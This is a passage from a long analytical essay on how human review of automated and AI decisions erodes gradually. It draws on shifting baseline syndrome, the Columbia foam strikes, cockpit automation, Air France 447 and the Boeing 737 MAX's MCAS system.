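| 0 | 100% | – | – |
| 1 | 95.0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 5% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 66.3% | 5% | 33.7% |
| 14 | 48.8% | 5% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 5% | 64.2% |

The alarm never rings if it compares each quarter with the last accepted level, but it rings in quarter three if it compares each quarter with the start. The data and the 10 per cent threshold are the same in both cases.

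The decline can happen without anyone deciding to cut anything. Suppose the company keeps the same reviewers, who check the same number of cases every week, while the number of decisions grows by 5.3 per cent a quarter. After 20 quarters the software makes 2.8 times as many decisions as at the start, and the reviewed share has fallen to 36 per cent. A manager who looked at staffing or the reviewers' output would see no change.

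Less review can also make the software look more accurate. If the software makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, and reviewers catch every mistake in the decisions they check, they find 10 per 1,000 at the start and between 3 and 4 at the end. Known mistakes have fallen by almost two thirds, although the software is no more accurate. A manager could cite that fall as a reason to review even less.

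Comparing with the last accepted level is still a sensible way to catch sudden breakdowns. The drawback of an alarm that compares with the starting level is that, once triggered, it keeps ringing until someone restores the old level of review or resets the baseline. If managers accept the new level and reset the baseline each time, the alarm rings six times in 20 quarters and review still falls to 36 per cent. But they have six occasions to ask whether they want the decline, and an alarm that compares with the last accepted level gives them none. Alarms that add up small deviations work on a similar principle to those that compare with the start.

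Feynman found that NASA had kept its standards in one area, the checking of the shuttle's flight software. After the programmers tested the software, an independent group took an adversarial attitude and tested it again as a customer would. Testing had turned up unexpected errors only about six times in the shuttle program's history, and staff studied the origin of each one. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests as unnecessary at such a late stage. Feynman urged NASA to resist, because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

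### The heap and the vague boundary

The table has no row in which the company plainly loses control of its decisions. The sorites puzzle, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to the ancient logician Eubulides, has the same structure. One grain of sand is not a heap. If some number of grains is not a heap, adding one more cannot turn it into one. Someone who keeps applying this rule must conclude that a million grains are not a heap.

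The version for control starts from the other end, with a company that reviews every decision and is in control. It assumes that reviewing one decision fewer in a thousand cannot end that control. After a thousand such cuts, the company would review nothing and still be in control. This conclusion is absurd, so the assumption must be wrong somewhere, although it seems right wherever anyone tests it.

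Philosophers disagree about where the heap argument goes wrong. Some think an exact boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. Others think the word "heap" allows many boundaries, so some grain must make the difference but no particular grain does. Still others treat truth as a matter of degree, so each step is almost true and the small errors add up. On all of these views, a series of steps can lead from clear control to a clear loss of control, even if nobody can say which step made the difference.

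The vagueness about where control ends favours whoever proposes the next step. An advocate of less review can ask why 81 per cent review is safe and 77 per cent is not, and an opponent has no good answer. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position when he could not quantify his concern about the cold. If the opponent has to show at every step exactly where control ends before anyone will stop, review can fall to zero.

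Some parts of control have an exact boundary, and people can miss that too. Suppose the imaginary refund desk receives 1,000 claims a week and a trained clerk can decide 100. The firm needs ten clerks to take the work back from the software. When one of the last ten leaves, the firm can no longer run the desk by hand without a growing backlog. Probably nobody will notice that day, because the software is deciding the claims.

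## How people lose knowledge of the starting point: shifting baselines

An alarm that compares today's practice with the starting level works only while someone knows what that level was. In his 1995 article *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists had lost track of the original size of fish stocks without noticing. Each generation measured change from the stocks it first knew, so nobody added up the losses. If stocks halve during each of three successive careers, each scientist sees a loss of half, but the total loss is seven-eighths.

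Recovery targets go wrong in the same way, because a scientist trying to restore a fish stock to normal will aim for the level she first knew. In a later essay in The Solutions Journal, Pauly extended the argument from fisheries to how each generation judges the world and society around it.

### Two kinds of forgetting

Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, distinguished two processes that Pauly's term can cover. In generational amnesia, older people know how things used to be, but the knowledge does not reach the young. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change have forgotten it and believe that things were always as they are now. Conversation between old and young can correct generational amnesia but not personal amnesia, because in that case the older people also misremember the past.

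They also set two conditions for identifying the syndrome. The environment must really have changed, and people's perceptions must differ in line with their age or experience. The first rules out the possibility that an old fisher's stories about giant fish are just nostalgia, and the second that people of all ages know what they have lost and accept it for other reasons. The second condition is better at detecting generational amnesia than forgetting shared by all ages. If everyone has forgotten equally, old and young will agree, and only an independent record can show that they are all mistaken.

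### What older people remember

Ten years after Pauly's article, researchers widely accepted his idea but had not tested it quantitatively. Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues did so in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), surveying 108 fishers from three generations in a part of Mexico where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day, they had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although people who remembered them were still alive.

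Age alone could explain some of this, since an older fisher has had more days to make a record catch and more years to see a site fail, but it hardly accounts for a 25-fold difference. Asking everyone about the same period makes the comparison fairer. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* did this and found that older fishers tended to report a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did.

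People who start after a loss can mistake it for the natural state. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports interviews with fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. Of the older beach-net fishers, 73 per cent recognized that a certain shark had been overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. Some fish that earlier crews had ignored or used as bait had since become the main catch.

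The syndrome also occurs among people who don't fish for a living. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires to ask the British public about long-term changes in ten bird species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), baselines seemed to shift with each generation, and a few participants showed personal amnesia, judging current numbers well but remembering no change. Older participants were more likely to know how far the house sparrow and the tree pipit had declined, and more likely to support protecting them. Older people may care more about birds for other reasons, so this does not prove that better memory caused the support.

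Other researchers have looked for the syndrome and not found it. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of six species, participants' experience had no significant effect on what they thought the current, maximum or target numbers were. Because a small sample can miss a real effect, the researchers checked what a larger one might have detected, and concluded that any effect would be too small to matter much in practice. Baselines therefore do not always shift when personnel change. The Mexican fishers had lived through a collapse, which may have given old and young more to disagree about.

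### Smaller fish at the same price

Documents can establish the first condition, a real change, more firmly than memories can. In Key West, Florida, boats have taken paying passengers to the reefs since at least the 1950s, and crews hung the day's biggest fish on a board at the dock. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 865 fish in a professional photographer's pictures from 1956 to 1985 and 410 in pictures she took in 2007. She used the display board for scale because its height had not changed.

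The average weight of a trophy fish fell by 88 per cent, from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg. In the early photographs, small fish lie in piles below the display board. By 2007, 72 per cent of the trophies on the board were snappers, with average lengths below 40 cm. Passengers kept paying between $40 and $48 a day in 2007 dollars, and surveys from 1982 to 2006 recorded no significant change in the number of people who came.

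McClenachan concluded that recreational fishers' baseline had shifted, but noted that the price data needed further analysis. She did not ask passengers what they considered a big fish, so they may have known that the fish were smaller and paid for a day at sea anyway.

The photographs also show how someone can keep good records and still miss a decline by recording the wrong quantity. Between the late 1950s and the period from 1965 to 1979, average trophy length hardly changed, from 91.7 to 90.0 cm. Over the same years, the largest kind of grouper fell from 66 to 33 per cent of the trophies' weight, as other large fish took its place. None of the 41 trophies photographed from 1980 to 1985 was a grouper of this kind. A captain who tracked only average length would have had no warning during the first two decades.

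### Five years to get used to the weather

Among fishers and birdwatchers, the sense of what is normal differs by generation, but a person's own sense of normal can also change within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured this with 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They identified posts about the weather by keyword. For each county and week of the year, they took the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a fixed reference and examined whether departures from it drew less comment where people had recently experienced similar ones.

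It did. Unusual cold drew extra comment at first, but after about five years of similar cold it drew none. Moore and colleagues estimated which past years had this effect and built a model of the temperature that people treat as normal in year y:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

T is the temperature in a given earlier year, and the weights w sum to one. The weather of two to eight years ago therefore sets the baseline, with the years two to four ago counting most.

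With a trailing baseline of this kind, a steady trend produces a small, constant surprise. Suppose for simplicity that all seven years count equally, so the baseline lags five years behind. If the climate warms by 0.05°C a year, every year feels 0.25°C too warm. The surprise is the same in the tenth year as in the eightieth, when the total rise has reached 4°C. Recent years actually count for more, so the real surprise would be even smaller. When Moore and colleagues applied their model to projections for a high-emissions future, 26 per cent of years in this century were cooler than people would expect.

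People might stop commenting on the cold because they have adapted to it, for example by buying better coats. To check this, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Unusual temperatures still went with gloomier posts after five to ten years of exposure, even though people had stopped remarking on them. Similarly, when a manager hears no complaints about a new way of working, staff may have grown used to its problems but still be affected by them.

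This is much faster than one generation replacing another, but it is not quite personal amnesia, because someone can stop posting about mild winters and still remember the snow of her childhood. The results are less precise for hot weather than for cold, and they cover ordinary temperatures, not storms, floods and fires, which may stay memorable for longer.

### Which past is the starting point?

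McClenachan's oldest photographs do not show an untouched reef, because commercial boats had already reduced the sharks in the 1930s and 1940s and had fished for large groupers since at least the 1880s. *Going Down in History* (Aguilera, 2009) quotes McClenachan's adviser, Jeremy Jackson, as saying that managers had made a worse mistake by assuming that the reefs of the 1980s were pristine. Climate scientists face the same difficulty in choosing a baseline. They compare today's temperatures with preindustrial ones or with a recent thirty-year average, and the data alone do not determine which to use.

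People can therefore dispute any choice of original state. But the trophies shrank by 88 per cent after the 1950s, whatever the reef looked like in 1850. A dated baseline is enough to measure change since that date, but claiming that things should return to it requires a separate argument.

Decisions made entirely by people had flaws too. At the imaginary refund desk, clerks misread receipts and treated similar customers differently before the desk had any software, and they probably also followed rules that somebody else had written into a spreadsheet. A manager could know how the desk used to work and still prefer the software. But she needs that knowledge to see how far the desk has moved and to judge whether the move was a good one.

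### What takes the place of generations

Soga and Gaston, in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, attribute the syndrome to a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of past conditions. An organization that hands decisions to AI can lose all three, and faster than a fishing village does.

Staff turnover is the closest match to Pauly's generations. A generation of fishers lasts decades, but a claims department may replace most of its people in a few years. The new head of refunds who compared fifty monthly checks with twenty had generational amnesia, since colleagues who remembered the earlier practice could have told her about it. Software also removes some chances to pass on this knowledge. A trainee once learned how the desk worked by deciding claims next to an experienced clerk, but the two have less reason to sit together if software decides the claims. This loss of knowledge about the former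 practice is separate from the loss of practised skill.

New users may never have worked without AI, and those who haven't cannot compare working with it to working alone. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary, argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI, and that firms now hire fewer of the juniors who would succeed them. If so, fewer people will learn the old baseline from those who remember it. But the claim about hiring is uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other explanations for the gap between junior and senior employment in software: interest rates, tax changes, and a correction after firms overhired following 2021. Analyses with firm-level controls find that AI's contribution to the gap appears only recently, if at all.

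Firms can also lose the starting point by replacing software, a problem with no real equivalent in fisheries. A firm usually tests a new version against the current one and then drops the old one. After several replacements, it may be unable to run the version it first came to trust. If the mix of claims has also changed, the firm cannot tell whether its latest error rate reflects better software or easier claims.

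Veterans' memories can mislead here too. A clerk who remembers the blunders of an earlier version may distrust a much better successor. Conservationists use the term "lifting baselines" for a related effect, in which people who arrive after a species has recovered do not know how scarce it was. The study of six species that found little sign of shifting baseline syndrome did suggest lifting baselines for one of them. At the refund desk, newcomers could believe the software had always been reliable and see no reason for checks that older colleagues had introduced after bad mistakes.

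Missing records make shifting baselines harder to correct. Many organizations probably never measured how often their staff made mistakes before the software came, because they had no reason to. They can then compare the software only with earlier software. A firm that deletes customer files after a few years, perhaps for good privacy reasons, also deletes the evidence of how people decided those cases.

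Some evidence of the starting point may survive by accident. The Key West captains displayed fish to advertise their trips, and photographs of the displays became data half a century later. Old staff rosters and training manuals could similarly show how many people once read claims and what they looked for, though a deliberate record would be better.

### Evidence from AI use in 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether AI users' sense of what is normal has shifted. It also found no measurements of how staff turnover, replaced versions or missing records affect what people remember about earlier practice. The account above is therefore inferred from research on fish, birds and weather.

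The closest direct evidence comes from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems and compares how long software developers take on tasks with and without AI tools. In an earlier round, experienced developers took between 2 and 39 per cent longer with AI. In the next round, significantly more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put off some others.

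Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that this round covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and that 30 to 50 per cent of developers withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. With AI, returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time and new recruits 4 per cent less, but both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable.

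These developers may still have remembered what work was like without AI, and some may have refused it for that reason. METR is losing its comparison because the people who could supply data on work without AI no longer want to. METR thinks the refusals probably make AI look less helpful than it is, since the developers who gain most from the tools are likely to be the ones who stay away, so the lost baseline may be hiding an improvement.

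A company with good logs could test for shifting baselines directly and fairly easily. Papworth and colleagues' first condition requires a real change, which the company could check by calculating from its logs the share of decisions people reviewed in each quarter. For the second, researchers would ask employees who joined in different years to estimate that share for one fixed date, such as January 2024. If recent recruits underestimated it and their longer-serving colleagues did not, that would be generational amnesia. If employees who were there at the time also underestimated it, they would have forgotten their own practice. The researchers should ask about the past before they ask how much review is enough today. A recruit may want less review because the software has improved, and that preference alone would not show that she had lost track of the starting point.

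## Whether naming the pattern prevents it: the Columbia foam strikes

Writing down the original standard does not always make people keep to it. NASA had a rule against debris for more than twenty years, from the beginning of the space shuttle program, and broke it on every flight. A piece of foam breached the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during its last launch, and the damage caused the shuttle to break up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan's book on Challenger, which gave this kind of drift a name, had been published seven years earlier.

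### A rule against debris

The shuttle's external tank held very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, so a layer of foam covered it to keep ice from forming. Falling ice or foam could damage the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA's design requirements did not allow the critical part of the tank to shed anything except material that heat normally wears away. The orbiter's heat shield had to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight falling an inch.

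Columbia's first flight, in April 1981, damaged so many heat-shield tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance. But the shuttle had come back, and NASA kept flying. Cameras later recorded foam coming off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures.

Foam damage became acceptable more easily than O-ring damage had. Vaughan points out that NASA expected every flight to wear out some tiles and had budgeted for replacing them since the design stage, so staff could treat foam damage as routine repair work. The O-ring engineers had also written memos about their concerns, while the Board found no such memos about foam. During the Challenger investigation, the program's manager, Arnold Aldrich, even used foam as an example of how well the shuttle program handled risk.

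### How foam became a maintenance matter

The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam, shaped by hand, where the front of the orbiter joined the tank. NASA first saw a piece of the ramp break off in 1983. It recorded an "in-flight anomaly", a label that required staff to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. They closed the anomaly by repairing the orbiter's tiles, and the review documents did not mention any fix for the foam loss.

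By 1990 NASA was calling foam strikes a "turnaround" issue, meaning work to do before the orbiter could fly again. In June 1992 a 26-by-10-inch piece of foam broke off a ramp and caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed the problem as an "accepted risk", a known danger that the program would tolerate, while the tank project closed it as "not a safety issue".

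From 1993 NASA also described foam losses as "in-family", or within its experience. It had introduced this category after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. In its comparison of the two accidents, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) noted that the category also reduced attention to familiar problems.

After unusually heavy damage in 1997, engineers spent nine flights testing fixes for another area of the tank. NASA closed the problem when foam loss there had fallen to an "acceptable level". That was about the level the shuttle had always experienced, and it still broke the rule.

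### The decision to keep flying

On 7 October 2002 a block of foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the ramp on Atlantis and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier ramp loss that it knew of. A board chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, decided against it and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, after the next launch. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

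At the review on 31 October, the tank project's manager argued that foam had not endangered an orbiter in 112 flights and that the ramp's design and manufacture had not changed, although the design had. NASA's safety office then estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramp would hold on the next flight. Its calculation left out three earlier foam losses, treated flights without pictures as flights without losses, and included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam.

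The Board later counted seven foam losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10 per cent. The seven include the loss on Columbia's last flight and two that nobody at NASA had noticed. Even the four that NASA knew about in October 2002 came to nearly 6 per cent of those flights.

After NASA's head of safety questioned the reasoning, reviewers agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", acknowledging that it could harm the orbiter. They then approved the launch, and engineers made no changes to the next two tanks.

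Production pressure probably influenced the decision. NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it would launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. Headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date, and a long delay to the next flight would have made NASA miss it.

### The refused pictures

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later foam from the left ramp struck its wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Engineers found the strike on film the next day but could not see how much damage it had done. Staff at the launch site asked the Defense Department to photograph the orbiter in space. Shuttle managers cancelled the request and apologized to the Department because the staff had not used the "proper channels".

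Managers told the team assessing the damage to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, without explaining how. As on the eve of the Challenger launch, the burden of proof had moved to the engineers who were worried, and this time they needed the pictures to meet it.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, repeatedly described foam as a turnaround issue. She was also due to manage the launch of the next mission, which a serious investigation might have delayed. Her team received only a short verbal summary of the engineers' damage analysis, and the summary left out the analysis's uncertainties.

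NASA had responded very differently in December 1988, when debris from a booster hit Atlantis on the second flight after Challenger. Mission Control had the crew inspect the orbiter the next day with a camera on its robotic arm. After landing, the ground crew found 707 marks and a missing tile. The tile had covered a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander believed that heat might have burned through without the plate. Columbia carried no robotic arm in 2003, but its managers did not obtain pictures by other means either. The Board blamed a lack of institutional memory.

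### What NASA knew of the diagnosis

There is little evidence about who at NASA had read Vaughan's book before 2003. On the day of the accident, she saw parallels with Challenger but warned that it was too early for firm conclusions (Salon, *First find out what happened — then find out why*, 2003). Days later Dittemore held up a piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it." In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan recalls being astonished at how closely this matched the O-ring history. NASA sought her advice after the Board published its report. Until then, many NASA staff had believed that the two accidents had nothing in common.

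NASA did know about the pattern in plainer words. The Rogers Commission had reported in 1986 that managers took growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time", and NASA had reorganized itself in response. Columbia is therefore a better test of whether an official description of the pattern, followed by reforms, is enough to prevent it than of whether knowing the phrase "normalization of deviance" helps.

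### What became of the reforms

The table combines the Board's findings with Vaughan's account.

| Problem found after Challenger | What NASA did | What had become of it by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff depended on the programs they checked | Set up a headquarters safety office, but without the direct authority the Commission had recommended | Each space center ran its own safety office, with money from the activities it oversaw |
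| Poor analysis of trends | Built systems to record and track all anomalies | No systematic way of spotting trends; two ramp losses had gone unnoticed |
| Too few safety staff | Hired more | Cuts had reversed the increase, and contractors did more of the work; one person held at least three safety posts |
| A launch schedule beyond NASA's means | Promised to put safety before schedule | The shuttle budget had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and managers were working to a fixed date |
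| A faulty booster joint | Redesigned and retested it before flying again | No joint had failed in 87 flights |

The engineering repair lasted, but the reforms that depended on money and independence did not. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

Vaughan attributes the return of the pattern partly to the Commission's focus on managers rather than NASA's culture. NASA replaced the managers. The White House and Congress then gave it a space station to build and less money to run the shuttle, and NASA cut safety staff again. Each safe flight made the cuts seem harmless. The reforms also reassured many staff, who thought an agency that had changed so much could not be the NASA that lost Challenger.

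She is wary of the usual explanation that people forget the lessons of a disaster, because outside pressure can undo reforms even when people remember why they made them. The change between 1988 and 2003 suggests that forgetting also played some part. Hindsight also exaggerates the failure of the reforms, since nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues looked at reported anomalies beyond foam strikes and found that the number of reports fell as flights accumulated before each of the two shuttle accidents. They suggested that staff had stopped reporting familiar problems. But a maturing vehicle should also have fewer new problems, so the trend alone does not show how much of the decline was due to normalization.

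### What changed after Columbia

The Board went further than the Rogers Commission. It blamed the White House and Congress as well as NASA, and called for a technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA heard that a new safety center was coming and began building one before it knew the details. When the report appeared, NASA found that its center was not the independent authority the Board wanted, and started work on a separate authority. The center remained useful for re-examining recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless.

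NASA found its culture harder to change. On 16 December 2003 it invited firms to bid for the work by 6 January, then extended the deadline by ten days. It wanted the culture transformed within 36 months. Vaughan saw this as the same deadline pressure that the Board had criticized. The winning firm surveyed staff, 40 per cent of whom replied, and concentrated on training managers to listen and engineers to speak up, but it did not change budgets, schedules or the distribution of power.

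After Vaughan explained the Board's findings to administrators at NASA headquarters, two of them asked her why the agency should not simply replace people like the engineer in each accident who had pressed his concerns and then backed down.

The next shuttle, Discovery, flew in July 2005, and cameras showed a large piece of foam coming off a different part of the tank and missing the orbiter. The crew inspected the heat shield in orbit, and NASA suspended launches even though the flight ended safely. Engineers removed the ramp that had shed the foam, and no shuttle flew again until July 2006. In 2002, by contrast, managers had reviewed a foam loss that did no serious harm and kept to the launch schedule.

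This was a better response, but it came on the first flight after a disaster. NASA had also been alert in 1988 but became less so over time. The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia and retired in 2011 without losing another crew. If the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights had continued, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 67 per cent, so this record is weak evidence that the reforms made flying safer.

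### What a name can do

Research in other industries doesn't yet show which countermeasures work. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases and narrowed 147 papers to 33 on high-risk industries such as healthcare, aviation and oil. Four themes recurred: the normalization of risk, production pressure, culture and a lack of bad consequences. But most of the papers were conceptual, and the reviewers did not grade their quality because the usual tools did not fit such work. They offer a preliminary framework of causes to help people develop interventions. It can guide what a remedy should address, but it doesn't show whether any particular remedy works.

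Naming the pattern has been most useful after accidents. Vaughan noticed that journalists began using her concepts early in the Columbia investigation, whether or not they quoted her. The Board used them too, and so looked beyond the managers who had refused requests for pictures to the twenty years of decisions that made refusing seem reasonable.

The term "normalization of deviance" is harder to apply before an accident. The reviewers of October 2002 could have known it and still thought it described other people, since their procedures allowed the foam loss. To apply it to themselves, they would have had to compare the foam loss with the original requirement, which was still in the specifications, instead of with previous flights.

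Someone who made that comparison would also have needed the power to act on it. The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia correctly recognized that the strike was outside NASA's experience, but they had no authority to get the pictures. The managers with that authority were also responsible for the schedule.

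## How automation changed what a pilot may decide

NASA's rule against debris stayed in the specifications while practice moved away from it. In airline cockpits, by contrast, regulators or airlines openly approved most transfers of decisions from crew to machine. In the 1950s an airliner might carry a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Large jets now fly with two pilots, and manufacturers want to leave one of them alone at the controls for part of the flight.

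### From five people to two

| Change | What pilots decided before | What they decided afterwards | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, common on airliners from the 1930s | Every movement of the controls | Which heading and height to hold, and when to take over | Airlines, for aircraft that national authorities had certified |
| Flight management computer, from the early 1980s | Speeds, and when to start descending | What to enter in the computer, and whether to follow its plan | Authorities that certified aircraft such as the Boeing 767 |
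| Two-person crew, standard on new jets from the 1980s | How to fly, while an engineer ran the engines, fuel and electrics | How to fly, and how to deal with faults in those systems | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the backing of a presidential task force in 1981 |
| Flight-envelope protection on the Airbus A320, 1988 | Any manoeuvre the controls physically allowed | Any manoeuvre within limits set by the computers | European authorities, then the FAA |

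Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early autopilot in Paris in 1914. Gyroscopes sensed when the aircraft tilted, and the device moved the controls to correct it. A pilot could easily take back control at any moment by switching the device off.

The flight management computer took over planning as well as steering. Before departure, the pilots enter the route, the aircraft's weight and a "cost index", which is the cost of the airline's time relative to the cost of fuel. The computer works out the cheapest speeds and the best point to start descending, then passes them to the autopilot. Pilots can overrule it, but the airline sets the cost index, so staff on the ground now make part of a choice that captains once made from tables and experience.

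Removing the flight engineer caused a long dispute. From the late 1940s, US rules required an engineer on airliners heavier than 80,000 pounds. In the 1960s the FAA replaced this weight limit with a judgment about workload and certified the first two-pilot jets. In 1981 the main American pilots' union threatened to stop flights over the issue. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, and the union agreed to accept its findings.

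The task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80, which the FAA had already certified, and the coming generation of Boeing and Airbus jets. It did not think a third crew member would make them safer. Two-person jets had been flying for about fifteen years, so it could compare their accident records with those of three-person jets, although the two groups also differed in size and routes. This was better evidence than NASA had for the O-rings. But the change was hard to undo. Boeing converted 767s it had already built with a flight engineer's station, and once airlines stopped training flight engineers, bringing them back would have meant redesigning cockpits.

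### Limits on what a pilot can command

On earlier airliners, a pilot who pulled hard enough could stall the aircraft, because the wings then met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The A320's sidestick sends the pilot's input to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or stalling. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the wings are to stalling.

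The drawback is that a pilot with a good reason to exceed a limit cannot do so. Boeing's 777 instead has controls that grow heavier near the limits, but a pilot can still exceed them by using more force.

Airbus's protections also depend on sensors. If the readings become unreliable, the computers remove some of the limits, and the same stick movement can then stall the aircraft.

### Air France 447

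Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode, or setting, an automatic system is in. In 1992 the crew of an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the entry meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 people.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with its captain asleep and two co-pilots at the controls. Airlines call one the "pilot flying" and the other the "pilot monitoring", who checks the instruments and the colleague's actions. While the autopilot is on, both mostly monitor.

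Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and the computers withdrew the protection against stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The one at the controls may have believed that the protection still worked, although the recordings don't show whether he did.

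The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, and neither colleague could explain what was happening. The stall warning added to the confusion. When the measured speed was very low, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. All 228 people on board died.

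The automation had left the pilots little to decide for hours. Then they had seconds to work out what had happened, in an aircraft that now followed different rules. Their lack of practice in flying by hand at that height probably made this harder. Crews on other flights had already lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and recovered. Air France had begun to replace the airspeed probes, but not yet on this aircraft, and the European regulator had decided a few months earlier that the incidents did not justify making replacement compulsory. The earlier recoveries were near misses, but people could take them as proof that crews would cope.

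### How MCAS grew

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Modifying the 737 was quicker than designing a new aircraft, and it spared airlines expensive simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which added lift when the nose was high. This made the control column easier to pull when the rules required it to get heavier. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

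| | Early design | Design from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When it acted | The wings met the air at a steep angle and g-force was high, at high speed | The wings met the air at a steep angle, at low speed too |
| Most it moved the tail each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| What had to trigger it | An angle sensor and an accelerometer | One angle sensor |

Boeing expanded MCAS because flight tests had shown that the control column was also too light at low speed, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Slow manoeuvres produce little g-force, so Boeing dropped the requirement that the accelerometer show high g-force before MCAS could activate. The 737 has two angle sensors, but MCAS read only one on each flight, so without that requirement a single broken sensor could set it off. If the pilot corrected the tail and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose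 down again five seconds later.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure for when the tail moves by itself. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing kept the rating when it more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail. Barkett and colleagues note that each change to MCAS was assessed and found acceptable.

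Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who dealt with training agreed, but they knew only about the high-speed version. Pilots who flew the previous 737 prepared for the MAX with a short course on a tablet. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, so it had a strong reason to keep differences between the models small.

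The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) points out, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate. Under this procedure, a manufacturer mainly has to justify what has changed since an earlier model, so a long series of modest changes can pass without anyone assessing the total. Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf. According to Barkett and colleagues, decades of successful collaboration had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work independently.

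### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018 a faulty angle sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail, and they landed safely. Their written report did not mention this step. The next day the same aircraft took off with another crew and no third pilot to help. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people.

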